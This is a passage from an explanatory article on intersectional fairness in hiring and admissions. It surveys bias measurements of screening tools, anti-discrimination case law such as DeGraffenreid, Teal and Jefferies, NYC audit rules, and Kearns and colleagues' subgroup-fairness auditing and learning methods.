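| Black women with degrees over white men without | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.56 |

The separate effects add up almost exactly to the full gap, which looks like the compounding in Policy C but does not rule out an interaction between race and sex. When two groups differ in every attribute, interactions between pairs of attributes cancel out of the comparison. The effects also add up under Policy A, where the gap between blue men and green women and both single-attribute gaps are zero. Testing for an interaction would require comparing, for instance, the race gap among men with the race gap among women.

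Education also differs from race and sex, since an employer may have good reason to prefer a graduate. When education is left out, the gap between Black women and white men is about 1.5 points for the loan and the interview, and 2.3 for the flat. The pattern also wasn't universal. White men without degrees had the lowest average, alone or tied, in 30 of the 54 combinations of model and setting.

Ratings like these affect applicants only if employers act on them, which they may well do. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated models that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the models' recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

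### A screening system in use

Evidence from real applicants is scarcer. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by the company pymetrics, whose models recommended some of them based on the results. For each position, pymetrics trained a model on the gameplay of at least 50 current employees.

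Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from white people and 52.5 per cent of those from Black people. The ratio is 0.90, above four-fifths. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as US guidelines require. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below four-fifths in 10.6 per cent of the positions they could test. About 26 per cent of Black people's applications went to these positions.

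Averaging across jobs can hide disparities just as averaging across sexes does in Policy A. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out in the total. Separating the positions revealed disparities that the total had hidden, whereas separating the departments at Berkeley made an apparent bias against women disappear.

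A job is not a protected attribute, so these results do not show how pymetrics treated Black women compared with Black men. That comparison requires both the race and the sex of each applicant, but the pymetrics records are missing race for about 60 per cent of applicants and sex for 52 per cent.

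## Individuals, groups and intersections in anti-discrimination law

If a Black woman suspects that an employer treats her the way Policy A treats blue women, her case depends on whom the court compares her with. Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids discrimination against "any individual" on the grounds it lists. American judges have repeatedly read this as protecting individuals rather than groups, though they still use group statistics as evidence. They have disagreed about whether a plaintiff can claim discrimination based on race and sex combined.

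### When a true average is no excuse

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required female employees to contribute 14.84 per cent more than comparable men for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average and the average woman's pension therefore costs more. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination.

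The scheme was fair by one group standard, because each sex paid what its own pensions were expected to cost. The department argued that equal contributions would force men to subsidise women. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, accepted that women live longer on average, but not that the department could treat each woman as if she would. Many women die sooner than the average man, and they would have taken home less pay while working and received nothing extra in retirement to make up for it. Title VII, Stevens wrote, requires "fairness to individuals, rather than fairness to classes". He added that group insurance commonly involves subsidies, such as those from healthy employees to unhealthy ones, and that only habit makes a subsidy between the sexes seem less fair.

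The Court asked whether the employer would have treated the person differently but for that person's sex. This test resembles individual fairness but requires much less. It compares a woman with a man otherwise in her position, so nobody has to supply a similarity metric for every pair of employees, and it covers only the attributes the statute lists. Policy B, the alphabetical rule, passes this test even though it violates the Lipschitz condition.

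The individual reading also protects members of majorities. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued her employer, an Ohio state agency, for discrimination. The federal appeals court for her region required majority-group plaintiffs to meet a higher standard of evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule and sent the case back (SCOTUSblog, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, 2025). According to PBS, Justice Jackson reasoned that Congress had given every "individual" the same protection, regardless of group.

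The leading case on university admissions is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down the use of race at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a university must treat applicants according to their experiences as individuals, not on the basis of race. A university may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, if it gives credit for a quality such as courage and not for race itself. Roberts also objected that the universities' racial categories were too coarse, since "Asian" put South Asian and East Asian applicants together. The policies would still have been unlawful with finer categories, because the Court rejected giving any weight to race. The same rule would forbid separate lotteries for blue and green applicants in the UNEQUAL pool. The dissenting justices answered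 that ignoring race in admissions leaves existing racial inequality in place, which is the egalitarian argument that Binns connects with statistical parity.

### Group figures as evidence

An employer can disadvantage a group without intending to. Duke Power, the employer in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements applied to everyone but excluded a disproportionate number of Black workers, and there was no evidence that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that they violated Title VII regardless of the company's motive.

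Lawyers call this disparate impact. The plaintiff must first show that a practice has a significantly worse effect on a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served as well.

For the first step, regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal guidelines of 1978, and generally treat a failure as evidence of adverse impact. In official answers to questions about the guidelines, published in 1979, the agencies told employers to compare men with women and racial groups with each other, but said that employers had no obligation to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup,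 though they added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. Their reasoning was a prediction about employers rather than a mathematical fact, since Policy A passes the four-fifths rule by colour and by sex but fails it across the intersections.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows how group evidence and individual rights can conflict. Connecticut required employees to pass a written examination before it would consider them for permanent posts as supervisors. It then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white candidates.

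| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sat the examination | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Four Black employees sued after failing the test. The state argued that the overall result, or "bottom line", favoured Black candidates. The Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that an employer cannot justify discriminating against some employees by treating other members of their group well. The extra promotions had gone to Black candidates who passed and did not help the 22 who had failed.

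Justice Powell, dissenting, objected that the plaintiffs had used one group statistic, the pass rate, to prove discrimination, but denied that another, the promotion rate, could disprove it. He accepted that Title VII aims to protect individuals, but argued that plaintiffs prove a disparate-impact claim by showing an effect on their group. He also feared that employers who could not afford to validate their tests would turn to simple quotas.

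Powell was right that the protection in *Teal* is not purely individual. Fifty-three white candidates also failed the examination, and if it was irrelevant to the job, it wronged them too. Yet they could not have used its effect on Black candidates to prove discrimination against themselves. But looking only at the final result, as Powell proposed, would let an employer keep an arbitrary barrier as long as it promoted enough other members of the disadvantaged group. *Teal* is best read as using a group statistic to identify a suspect barrier, then giving a claim to each member of the disadvantaged group whom the barrier stopped.

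Federal enforcement of the disparate-impact doctrine has since shrunk. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority the law allows. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, decided to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Workers can still sue on their own, because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Rejected university applicants cannot bring disparate-impact suits under Title VI of the same Act, which covers federally funded institutions, because *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) limited private suits under Title VI to intentional discrimination. Disparate-impact rules under Title VI therefore depend on the agencies that issue them, and in December 2025 the Justice Department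 removed them from its own regulations.

### Five women against General Motors

In 1975, five Black women sued General Motors (GM) over layoffs at its car plant in St. Louis. According to the Eighth Circuit's ruling on their appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It also employed women in the "cushion room", where workers made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

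In the recession that followed, GM laid off the most recently hired workers first, under an agreement with the union. In January 1974 it cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. Every Black woman in production lost her job, and the only Black woman left was the janitor. The five women argued that, through the layoffs, the seniority rule perpetuated the effects of GM's earlier refusal to hire Black women.

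The district court that first heard the case, in 1976, refused to consider Black women as a group. It would examine the complaint for race discrimination or for sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It then rejected the sex claim, partly because GM had hired women before the Civil Rights Act took effect, although those women were white. The court considered the race claim viable but wanted the plaintiffs to join another race discrimination lawsuit against GM. They objected that this would defeat the purpose of a case about Black women.

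On appeal, the judges wrote that they did not "subscribe entirely" to this reasoning, but they upheld part of the result because the Supreme Court had just issued two rulings that protected seniority systems. The case is a clear example of reasoning that misses an intersection, though even a court willing to recognise a combined race and sex claim might have left the layoffs in place because of those rulings.

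### Crenshaw's analysis

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989). She argued that courts had modelled sex discrimination on the experience of white women and race discrimination on that of Black men, so they protected a Black woman only as far as her experience matched one or the other. She called this problem intersectionality.

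Other courts made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman alleged that her employer discriminated by race and sex in promotions. Over the period in dispute, white men held 70 to 77 per cent of first-level supervisory posts, and Black women held 0 to 2.2 per cent. The court refused to let Moore represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, which the court found insufficient because promoting just two Black women would have brought the group up to its expected share. In *Payne v. Travenol*, judges found extensive racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant but refused to extend the remedy to Black men, because the plaintiffs were Black women whose interests might conflict with the men's.

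Crenshaw acknowledged that these criticisms might look inconsistent, because courts had harmed Black women in one case by treating them as the same as white women and in the others by treating them as too different. She answered by comparing discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from any direction, or several cars at once, can cause an accident. A Black woman may suffer the discrimination that white women suffer, the discrimination that Black men suffer, both together, or a kind directed only at Black women. The last two possibilities correspond to gaps that add up, as under Policy C, and to a gap that exists only in the combination, as under Policy A.

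The analysis also shows a weakness in asking whether a person would have fared better but for one attribute. Crenshaw described a basement in which disadvantaged people stand on one another's shoulders. Those with a single disadvantage can climb out through a hatch in the ceiling, because they can say that they would be upstairs but for that disadvantage. People lower down, who have several, cannot say that. If a university admitted only blue men, it would reject a green woman, but it would also reject a green man or a blue woman, so changing one of her attributes at a time would not reveal the discrimination against her.

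Separate admission rates by colour and by sex would expose that policy but not Policy A. The individual question works well for Policy A, because a qualified blue woman would be three times as likely to be admitted if she were a man. Courts can rarely observe what would have happened if the same person had belonged to a different group, so they compare groups. The choice of comparison group therefore decides many cases.

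### How many combinations should a court recognise?

The judge in *DeGraffenreid* feared that allowing new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" would open "the hackneyed Pandora's box" and give Black women greater standing than Black men. This fear is partly reasonable, because an employer that must defend its record on every combination of attributes will sometimes have bad figures by chance alone. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal court in Washington accepted combined claims but, for a similar reason, limited them to two attributes.

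Crenshaw replied to the charge of special standing by arguing that white men already bring combined claims. A white man who alleges "reverse discrimination" would fail if he had to prove race and sex discrimination separately, because the employer could rebut the first claim by pointing to the white women it hired and the second by pointing to the Black men. Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected such a man's claim for combining race and sex. Because judges saw white men as the norm, they treated Black women, but not white men, as a compound class.

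This reply refutes the idea that Black women were asking for a privilege, but it does not reduce the number of combinations. That number is a greater problem for a regulator who must check every group than for a court hearing one plaintiff, who brings only her own combination. Chance can still mislead the court, because people from the groups with the worst figures are the most likely to sue, but the employer can respond with evidence about how it made the decision.

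Four years after *DeGraffenreid*, another appeals court allowed a claim that combined race and sex, in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (Randall, 1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied repeatedly for promotion at a non-profit organisation in Houston. Every post went to a man or to a woman who was not Black. The trial court found no race discrimination, since the latest post had gone to a Black man, and no sex discrimination, partly because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory jobs. The appeals court ruled that the trial court must also consider discrimination against Black women as such, and in doing so must treat Black men and white women as outside Jefferies' group.

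The majority gave three reasons. The statute lists race, colour, religion, sex "or" national origin, which the judges took to cover any or all of these. The House of Representatives had rejected an amendment that would have banned only discrimination based "solely" on sex. And courts already protected subclasses of women, such as mothers of young children, in "sex plus" cases. The majority wrote that it would be illogical to protect women with children but not Black women, when race is itself a forbidden ground.

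Randall disagreed with this part of the ruling in a footnote. In the "sex plus" cases, employers had combined sex with an apparently neutral factor, so Randall thought those cases could not settle how to use evidence about white women and Black men when both factors are protected. Randall wanted the trial court to work through the consequences for proof first. The precedents do leave this question open, but the majority's main argument does not depend on them. The majority reasoned that if good treatment of Black men and white women always defeats the claim, an employer can exclude Black women without legal risk.

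The federal appeals court for the western states went further in *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994). Maivan Clech Lam, a woman of Vietnamese descent, was one of four finalists to direct a law school's Pacific Asian programme when the faculty cancelled the search. A colleague testified that the professor who had chaired the appointments committee was biased against women and Asians. The trial court had rejected Lam's claim without a trial, partly because the school had shown interest in an Asian man and later offered the job to a white woman. Judge Reinhardt called this an "almost mathematical" treatment that looked for racism and sexism separately. Asian women face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women share, so the court had to ask whether the school discriminated on the combination of race and sex.

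*Lam's Legacy*, a law review article, notes that commentators often call the *Lam* decision the "high water mark" of intersectional law under Title VII, but it did not make such claims easy to prove. Reinhardt ordered a trial over the cancelled search but upheld the judgment against Lam over a second search, where the trial court had found no bias. The plaintiff in *Jefferies* also won only another hearing. Both rulings changed which comparisons count, but plaintiffs still had to prove discrimination.

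### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool within the year before its use, and must publish a summary. The auditor must calculate selection rates, or rates of scoring above the median, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by the highest one. If the law covered universities, an audit of Policy A would report ratios of 1.00 for both colours and both sexes, but 0.33 for blue women and green men.

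The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish the 0.33 and keep the tool, although the figure might help a rejected candidate sue under another law. The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if the summary gives the reason, the number of people in the category and their rate. This exemption depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. In a pool of 400 it covers groups of seven or fewer, which are too small for a reliable comparison, but in a pool of 100,000 it could cover a group of nearly 2,000, which is large enough for one.

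In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered. The city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

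### Britain and the European Union

In the British case *Bahl v Law Society* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal hearing an Asian woman's complaint should have made separate findings on race and on sex. Section 14 of the Equality Act 2010 was meant to solve this problem by allowing claims based on a combination of two protected attributes, without requiring proof of discrimination on either one separately. Parliament set the limit at two to address fears of endless combinations. The section covers only direct discrimination, so it would not cover a neutral rule with a worse effect on Black women. Ministers never brought it into force, and in April 2025 the government was still asking for evidence on how to strengthen protection against combined discrimination.

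The EU's Court of Justice took a position close to the *DeGraffenreid* court's in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris, a retired lecturer, wanted his pension to pass to his male partner if he died first. The scheme paid survivors only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60, so no gay man of his age could have met the condition. The court found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation and none by age. It added that combining the two grounds could not create discrimination if neither ground did so alone. Policy A is a counterexample to that statement if each ground is judged by its average, as in the single-attribute checks.

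EU legislation has since moved away from this position in one field, pay. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to put into national law by 7 June 2026, defines pay discrimination to include discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as race, religion, disability or age. This definition does not oblige employers to collect data on any ground except sex. A Black woman can therefore allege that she is paid less because of her race and sex together, but her employer need not hold the figures that would show whether other Black women are also paid less.

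## Subgroup fairness: one standard for a large family of groups

Some judges and legislators feared endless combinations of attributes, so they allowed a claim to combine only two. Subgroup fairness, as Kearns and colleagues define it, has no such limit, and it may protect millions of subgroups. The difficulties are mostly practical, since an auditor cannot check millions of subgroups one at a time, and correcting a rule for one subgroup may harm another.

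### Why the family needs a limit

No standard can cover every conceivable subgroup, because the people a rule misclassifies, such as qualified applicants who receive no offer, are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues compare protecting such a group to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in one dataset.

Describing subgroups only by protected attributes rules out "the rejected applicants" as a group, but very detailed attributes can still pick out the same people. Suppose the university treats age as protected and records exact dates of birth. An auditor who may list any set of dates could list those of the rejected applicants. The 400 applicants have about 10¹²⁰ possible subsets, and a search through all of them would always find one with a terrible admission rate. Kearns and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier auditing method, by Zhang and Neill, that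 tried to cover all possible subgroups.

The family therefore needs a fixed form of description. One form is the conjunction, which joins characteristics with "and", as in "blue and a woman". In 2017, for example, Facebook's hate-speech policy protected Black women as a group because race and sex were both protected attributes. A broader form is the linear threshold, which gives each protected attribute a weight, adds up a person's weighted values and includes everyone whose total passes a cut-off. It can handle attributes that vary by degree, such as income, and can also express any conjunction of yes-or-no attributes.

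### Share times gap

Let G be the family and g one subgroup in it, with g(x) = 1 for people whose protected attributes x put them in the subgroup. Kearns and colleagues define two quantities:

share(g) = P(g(x) = 1)

gap(g) = |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | g(x) = 1)|

The share is the subgroup's proportion of the population, and the gap is the distance between its admission rate and the overall rate. A rule meets the standard if, for every g in G,

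share(g) × gap(g) ≤ γ

where γ, the Greek letter gamma, is the amount of unfairness allowed. Policy A, which admits 30 blue men, 10 blue women, 10 green men and 30 green women, gives these values:

| Subgroup under Policy A | Share | Admission rate | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue applicants | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Men | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue men | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
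| Blue women | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Blue men and green women together | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

If the family contains the groups defined by colour, sex or both, the largest value is 0.025, so Policy A passes at γ = 0.03 and fails at γ = 0.02. With 400 applicants, 0.025 means that blue women receive 10 fewer places than they would at the overall rate, while a γ of 0.02 allows a difference of only 8.

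Whether a policy passes can depend on the family, as the last row of the table shows. The group in that row, "blue men and green women together", is neither a conjunction nor a linear threshold. Any set of weights gives a blue man and a green woman the same combined total as a blue woman and a green man, so no cut-off can include the first two and exclude the others. A family that allowed "or" as well as "and" would contain this group, and Policy A would fail at γ = 0.03 too.

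The same formula works for other statistics. For false positive rates, the share is the fraction of the whole population that is both unqualified and in the subgroup, and the gap is the difference in false positive rates. Kearns and colleagues call this version equal opportunity, although Hardt and colleagues use that name for equal chances among the qualified. Policy A passes the false-positive version at any γ because it admits no unqualified applicants. In the version for qualified applicants, blue men have a share of 0.10 and a gap of 0.25, so the product is again 0.025.

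When γ = 0 and the family includes every intersection, the standard requires decisions to be statistically independent of all the protected attributes jointly. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) defines subgroup fairness this way and penalizes departures from that independence during training.

### VC dimension and sample size

An auditor usually sees a sample of decisions and wants to know how the rule treats the whole population. With millions of subgroups, some will look badly treated in the sample by chance. This risk depends on how flexibly the family of subgroups can separate people, which is measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people such that, for every subset of them, some subgroup in the family includes everyone in that subset and no one else in the set.

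The family defined by colour, sex or both has a VC dimension of 2, because its subgroups can divide some pairs of people in every possible way, but no set of three. For a blue man and a blue woman, "blue" includes both, "blue men" and "blue women" include one each, and "green" includes neither. If the third person is a green man, for instance, no subgroup contains the blue woman and the green man without the blue man, who shares an attribute with each of them. Linear thresholds on 18 attributes have a VC dimension of 19. The family of all subsets can divide any set of people in every way, so its VC dimension has no limit.

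Kearns and colleagues show that, with high probability, the value of share × gap in a random sample of m people is close to its true value for every subgroup in the family at once. Leaving out constants and a term for the level of confidence, the error is at most about

√((V_G + V_H) × log m / m)

Here V_G is the VC dimension of the family, and V_H is the VC dimension of the set of decision rules the institution chose from. To audit one fixed rule, a sample on the order of d/ε² people is enough to estimate the rates for all combinations of d yes-or-no attributes with an error of ε. Ten attributes and an error of 0.01 would require roughly 100,000 people, though the omitted constants could change that figure considerably. Going from ten attributes to twenty raises the number of combinations from 1,024 to more than a million but only doubles the required sample.

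The weighting by share makes this possible. A sample of 1,000 people might include only three members of some subgroup, far too few to estimate their admission rate. Whatever that rate is, their small share keeps the product small. The weighting also means that the standard can overlook severe treatment of a small group.

### Auditing as a learning problem

The worst subgroup can be hard to find even with enough data. Kearns and colleagues show that searching for it amounts to predicting the decisions from the protected attributes alone, a familiar task in machine learning. If membership of a subgroup helps predict who gets an offer, the rule treats that subgroup differently.

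Consider their all-or-nothing example, moved to the pool of 400, in which every blue man and every green woman gets an offer and nobody else does. Someone who guesses that blue men get offers and everyone else is rejected is right about 75 per cent of applicants, since only the green women are misjudged. Someone who guesses that blue applicants get offers is right 50 per cent of the time, no better than tossing a coin. When half the population receives offers, the accuracy of such a guess for a subgroup that does better than average is exactly

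½ + 2 × share × gap

For blue men this accuracy is ½ + 2 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 75 per cent. For a subgroup that does worse than average, the opposite guess has this accuracy. Finding the largest violation is therefore the same as finding the most accurate guess.

When offers are rarer, plain accuracy is misleading. Under Policy A, guessing that everyone is rejected is right 80 per cent of the time, while "is a blue man" is right only 70 per cent of the time. The auditor can correct for this by giving the 80 admitted applicants the same total weight as the 320 rejected ones. "Is a blue man" then scores about 58 per cent and "is blue" exactly 50 per cent.

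*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem that explains why the correction works. The difference between a subgroup's proportion of the people accepted and its proportion of the people rejected equals share × gap, divided by P(D = 1) × P(D = 0). Blue men are 37.5 per cent of those Policy A admits and about 21.9 per cent of those it rejects. The difference is 0.156, which is 0.025 divided by 0.2 × 0.8. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so the subgroup that best distinguishes the accepted from the rejected also has the largest violation.

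The prediction task linked to auditing is what learning theorists call agnostic learning: finding the best description in a family without assuming that any description fits perfectly. Learning theorists have shown that this task is very hard in the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues conclude from the link that auditing is too, even for conjunctions and linear thresholds. Under standard assumptions about computation, there are populations for which no auditing method succeeds if its running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

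Heuristics can still work, because the theorem concerns worst-case populations and the one being audited may be easier. Methods such as logistic regression are not guaranteed to find the best prediction rule, but they often find good ones on real data. Kearns and colleagues prove the equivalence separately for each population, so a method that predicts the decisions well on a given dataset can also audit it.

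If a heuristic audit finds a subgroup that breaks the standard, anyone can confirm the violation by counting its members and their offers. But finding no such subgroup doesn't show that the rule is fair, because the search may have missed one.

### A game between a Learner and an Auditor

An institution that finds a violation still has to repair its rule. Kearns and colleagues treat the repair as a game between two algorithms. The Learner proposes decision rules and tries to keep errors and penalties low. The Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation and imposes a penalty for it. In the version they tested, the game runs as follows:

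1. The Learner starts with an arbitrary rule, and no penalties apply.
2. In each round, the Learner chooses the rule with the lowest total of errors and penalties. The penalties are averaged over all the subgroups that the Auditor has named in earlier rounds.
3. The Auditor examines an even mix of the Learner's rules so far and finds the subgroup with the largest share × gap. If the value exceeds γ, the Auditor places the whole of a fixed penalty on that subgroup. Otherwise it adds no penalty in that round.
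4. After the last round, the institution uses the even mix of all the rules, drawing one at random to decide each case.

The penalties change how much each mistake counts against the Learner. Suppose the standard concerns false positives, blue men are a quarter of the unqualified applicants, and the Auditor has found that the rules accept unqualified blue men too often. With an average penalty of 5, wrongly accepting a blue man counts as much as 4.75 ordinary mistakes. Wrongly accepting anyone else counts in the Learner's favour, by a quarter of a mistake, because it raises the overall false positive rate towards that of blue men. The Learner may then overcorrect and favour other groups, which the Auditor will name in a later round.

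Mixing rules can cancel such errors. Suppose one rule accepts just the blue men and green women, and another accepts just the blue women and green men. Each is as unfair to the intersections as a rule can be, but choosing between them with equal probability gives everyone a 50 per cent chance. The formula depends only on these chances, so it is satisfied even if the institution draws one rule and applies it to the whole pool, which gives every offer to two intersections. The results are roughly equal only if the institution draws a rule separately for each applicant.

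The game always has a solution, because a rule that rejects everyone satisfies the standard. At the equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy, the Learner's mix has the lowest error that the standard permits. Kearns and colleagues prove that another version of the game, in which the Learner adds random noise to the costs before choosing, comes close to this equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only moderately with the data. For 1,994 records, a margin of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula still gives about 66 billion rounds.

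They therefore tested the simpler version, fictitious play, which has a guarantee only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Both guarantees also assume that each player always finds its best move. Finding that move is a learning problem of the same hard kind as the audit, so in practice both players use linear regression and may miss the best move.

### The 2018 experiments

The first test used data on 1,994 US communities, with 18 protected attributes that mostly describe their racial make-up. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30 per cent for violent crime, so always predicting "lower crime" gives an error of 30 per cent. The compromises the game produced ranged from an error of 12 per cent with subgroup unfairness of 0.025 to an error of about 21 per cent with no unfairness. Eliminating subgroup unfairness therefore roughly halved the model's improvement over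 the constant guess.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) extended the test to four datasets. The decision rules were linear thresholds on all available features, and the subgroups were defined by linear thresholds on the protected features. The fairness standard applied to false positive rates. For comparison, the researchers also trained rules to be fair on one attribute at a time, then audited them for subgroup unfairness.

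| Dataset and prediction | Records | Protected attributes | Error of a constant guess | Subgroup unfairness after single-attribute training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Communities and Crime: high violent crime | 1,994 | 18 | 30% | Much higher than after subgroup training |
| Law School: passing the bar examination | 2,053 | 4 | 49% | About the same |
| Adult: income of at least $50,000 | 2,021 | 3 | 50% | Much higher |
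| Student: course performance | 396 | 5 | 47% | 0.002 at best, compared with 0 |

On the crime data, subgroup training cut unfairness from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rose from 12 to 16 per cent. For a subgroup whose lower-crime communities make up a tenth of the data, this means the gap in false positive rates fell from 26 points to less than 5. The largest discrepancy fell from about 52 wrongly flagged communities to fewer than 10.

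Single-attribute checks were not enough on three of the datasets, and the Adult data had only three protected attributes, so the problem can arise with just a few. Reducing single-attribute unfairness usually reduced subgroup unfairness too, though by less than subgroup training did. The Student result deserves little weight because an unfairness of 0.002 among 396 students is a discrepancy of less than one student.

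Kearns and colleagues measured accuracy and fairness on the same records they used for training. Their experiments therefore show that a rule can be accurate and fair to many subgroups on known data, but not that it would stay fair to new people. Without a separate test, the comparison with single-attribute training is also less certain, because some of the subgroup unfairness that remained after that training may be due to chance.

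The game settled within thousands of rounds on the law school data, but it was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds on the Adult data. The researchers could still use it to search for good rules, because each round yields a pair of values for error and unfairness, and they could keep the best pairs. In a few cases, single-attribute training produced a slightly better pair than the game did. This would be impossible if the players always made the best available moves, so the regression heuristic must have missed some.

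Kearns and colleagues also checked whether the Auditor was missing violations. They reduced the protected attributes in the crime data to two, the percentages of white and of Black residents, and measured the unfairness of 400 subgroups directly. At the start, communities with many white and few Black residents had too many false positives, and 61 per cent of the subgroups had unfairness above 0.02. By the seventh round the bias had reversed and was against predominantly Black communities, and by the thirteenth it had reversed again. The swings then shrank. After 1,301 rounds no subgroup's unfairness exceeded 0.0028, so the heuristic had worked, at least with two attributes.

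### Exact search

With more attributes, the regression-based Auditor misses violations. Němeček and colleagues replaced it with mixed-integer optimisation, which finds the best solution to a problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. To search conjunctions, they give each characteristic an unknown that is 1 if the description includes it and 0 if not. The solver can rule out many descriptions at once by proving that none of them beats the best one found so far. Its running time can still grow exponentially in the worst case, as the hardness theorem implies.

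They used five sets of Californian census data, each with 80,329 to 378,817 people and 4 to 12 protected attributes. The largest family contained about 56 million conjunctions. They tested the search on samples of 50,000 people, treating recorded facts, such as whether a person was employed, as the decisions to audit. For conjunctions, the solver found the worst subgroup and proved that no other was worse within ten minutes. For linear thresholds, it ran out of time before it could prove this, but given almost three hours it consistently found notably more unfairness than the 2018 Auditor. A rule that passes the older audit may therefore still break the standard.

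How a group is described also affects what people can do with the result. In data on travel times, the worst conjunction was "white women", a description that an institution could act on and a plaintiff could use in court. The worst linear threshold was a sum of 18 weighted terms, and nobody could easily tell which people it covered.

Němeček and colleagues also trained rules with this search. Their procedure resembles the game, but it responds to a violation with a strict constraint instead of the Auditor's penalty. Whenever the solver finds a candidate rule, a second search looks for a subgroup for which the rule violates the standard. If there is one, the solver adds a constraint for that subgroup and continues. No run needed more than 47 constraints, even when the family contained millions of subgroups, because correcting the worst violations brought the rest below γ. The result is a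 single yes-or-no rule, so the institution doesn't have to draw rules at random.

They tested these rules on people who were not in the training data, which the 2018 experiments had not done. For most datasets the limit, γ, was 0.01, a discrepancy of 100 people in a sample of 10,000. The rules met this limit almost exactly on the training data. On new people, the violations were mostly below 1.5 times the limit, and the loss of accuracy was modest and sometimes negligible. On data about public health insurance, the 2018 method was less accurate and exceeded the limit even on its training data.

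The method's main weakness is that it scales poorly. The solver had four hours to find each simple linear rule. When the researchers tried sets of three "if" conditions instead, it sometimes failed to find an accurate rule in that time. Conjunctions also require someone to divide attributes such as age into bands, and the choice of bands can change which subgroup looks worst.

### Many attributes, few people

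Exact search finds the worst subgroup in the data, but with many attributes most intersections have hardly anyone in them. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) converts the 18 protected attributes in the crime data to yes-or-no values, giving 262,144 possible intersections for 1,994 communities. Only 1,180 of these contained any communities, and 1,175 of those each held at most 1 per cent of the data.

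Their method protects groups that are large enough to measure: every group defined by one or two attributes, and any full intersection above a minimum size. The method also compares the whole distribution of a model's scores. The γ standard compares only the share of people above a cut-off, so it can miss large differences in scores between groups with equal acceptance rates.

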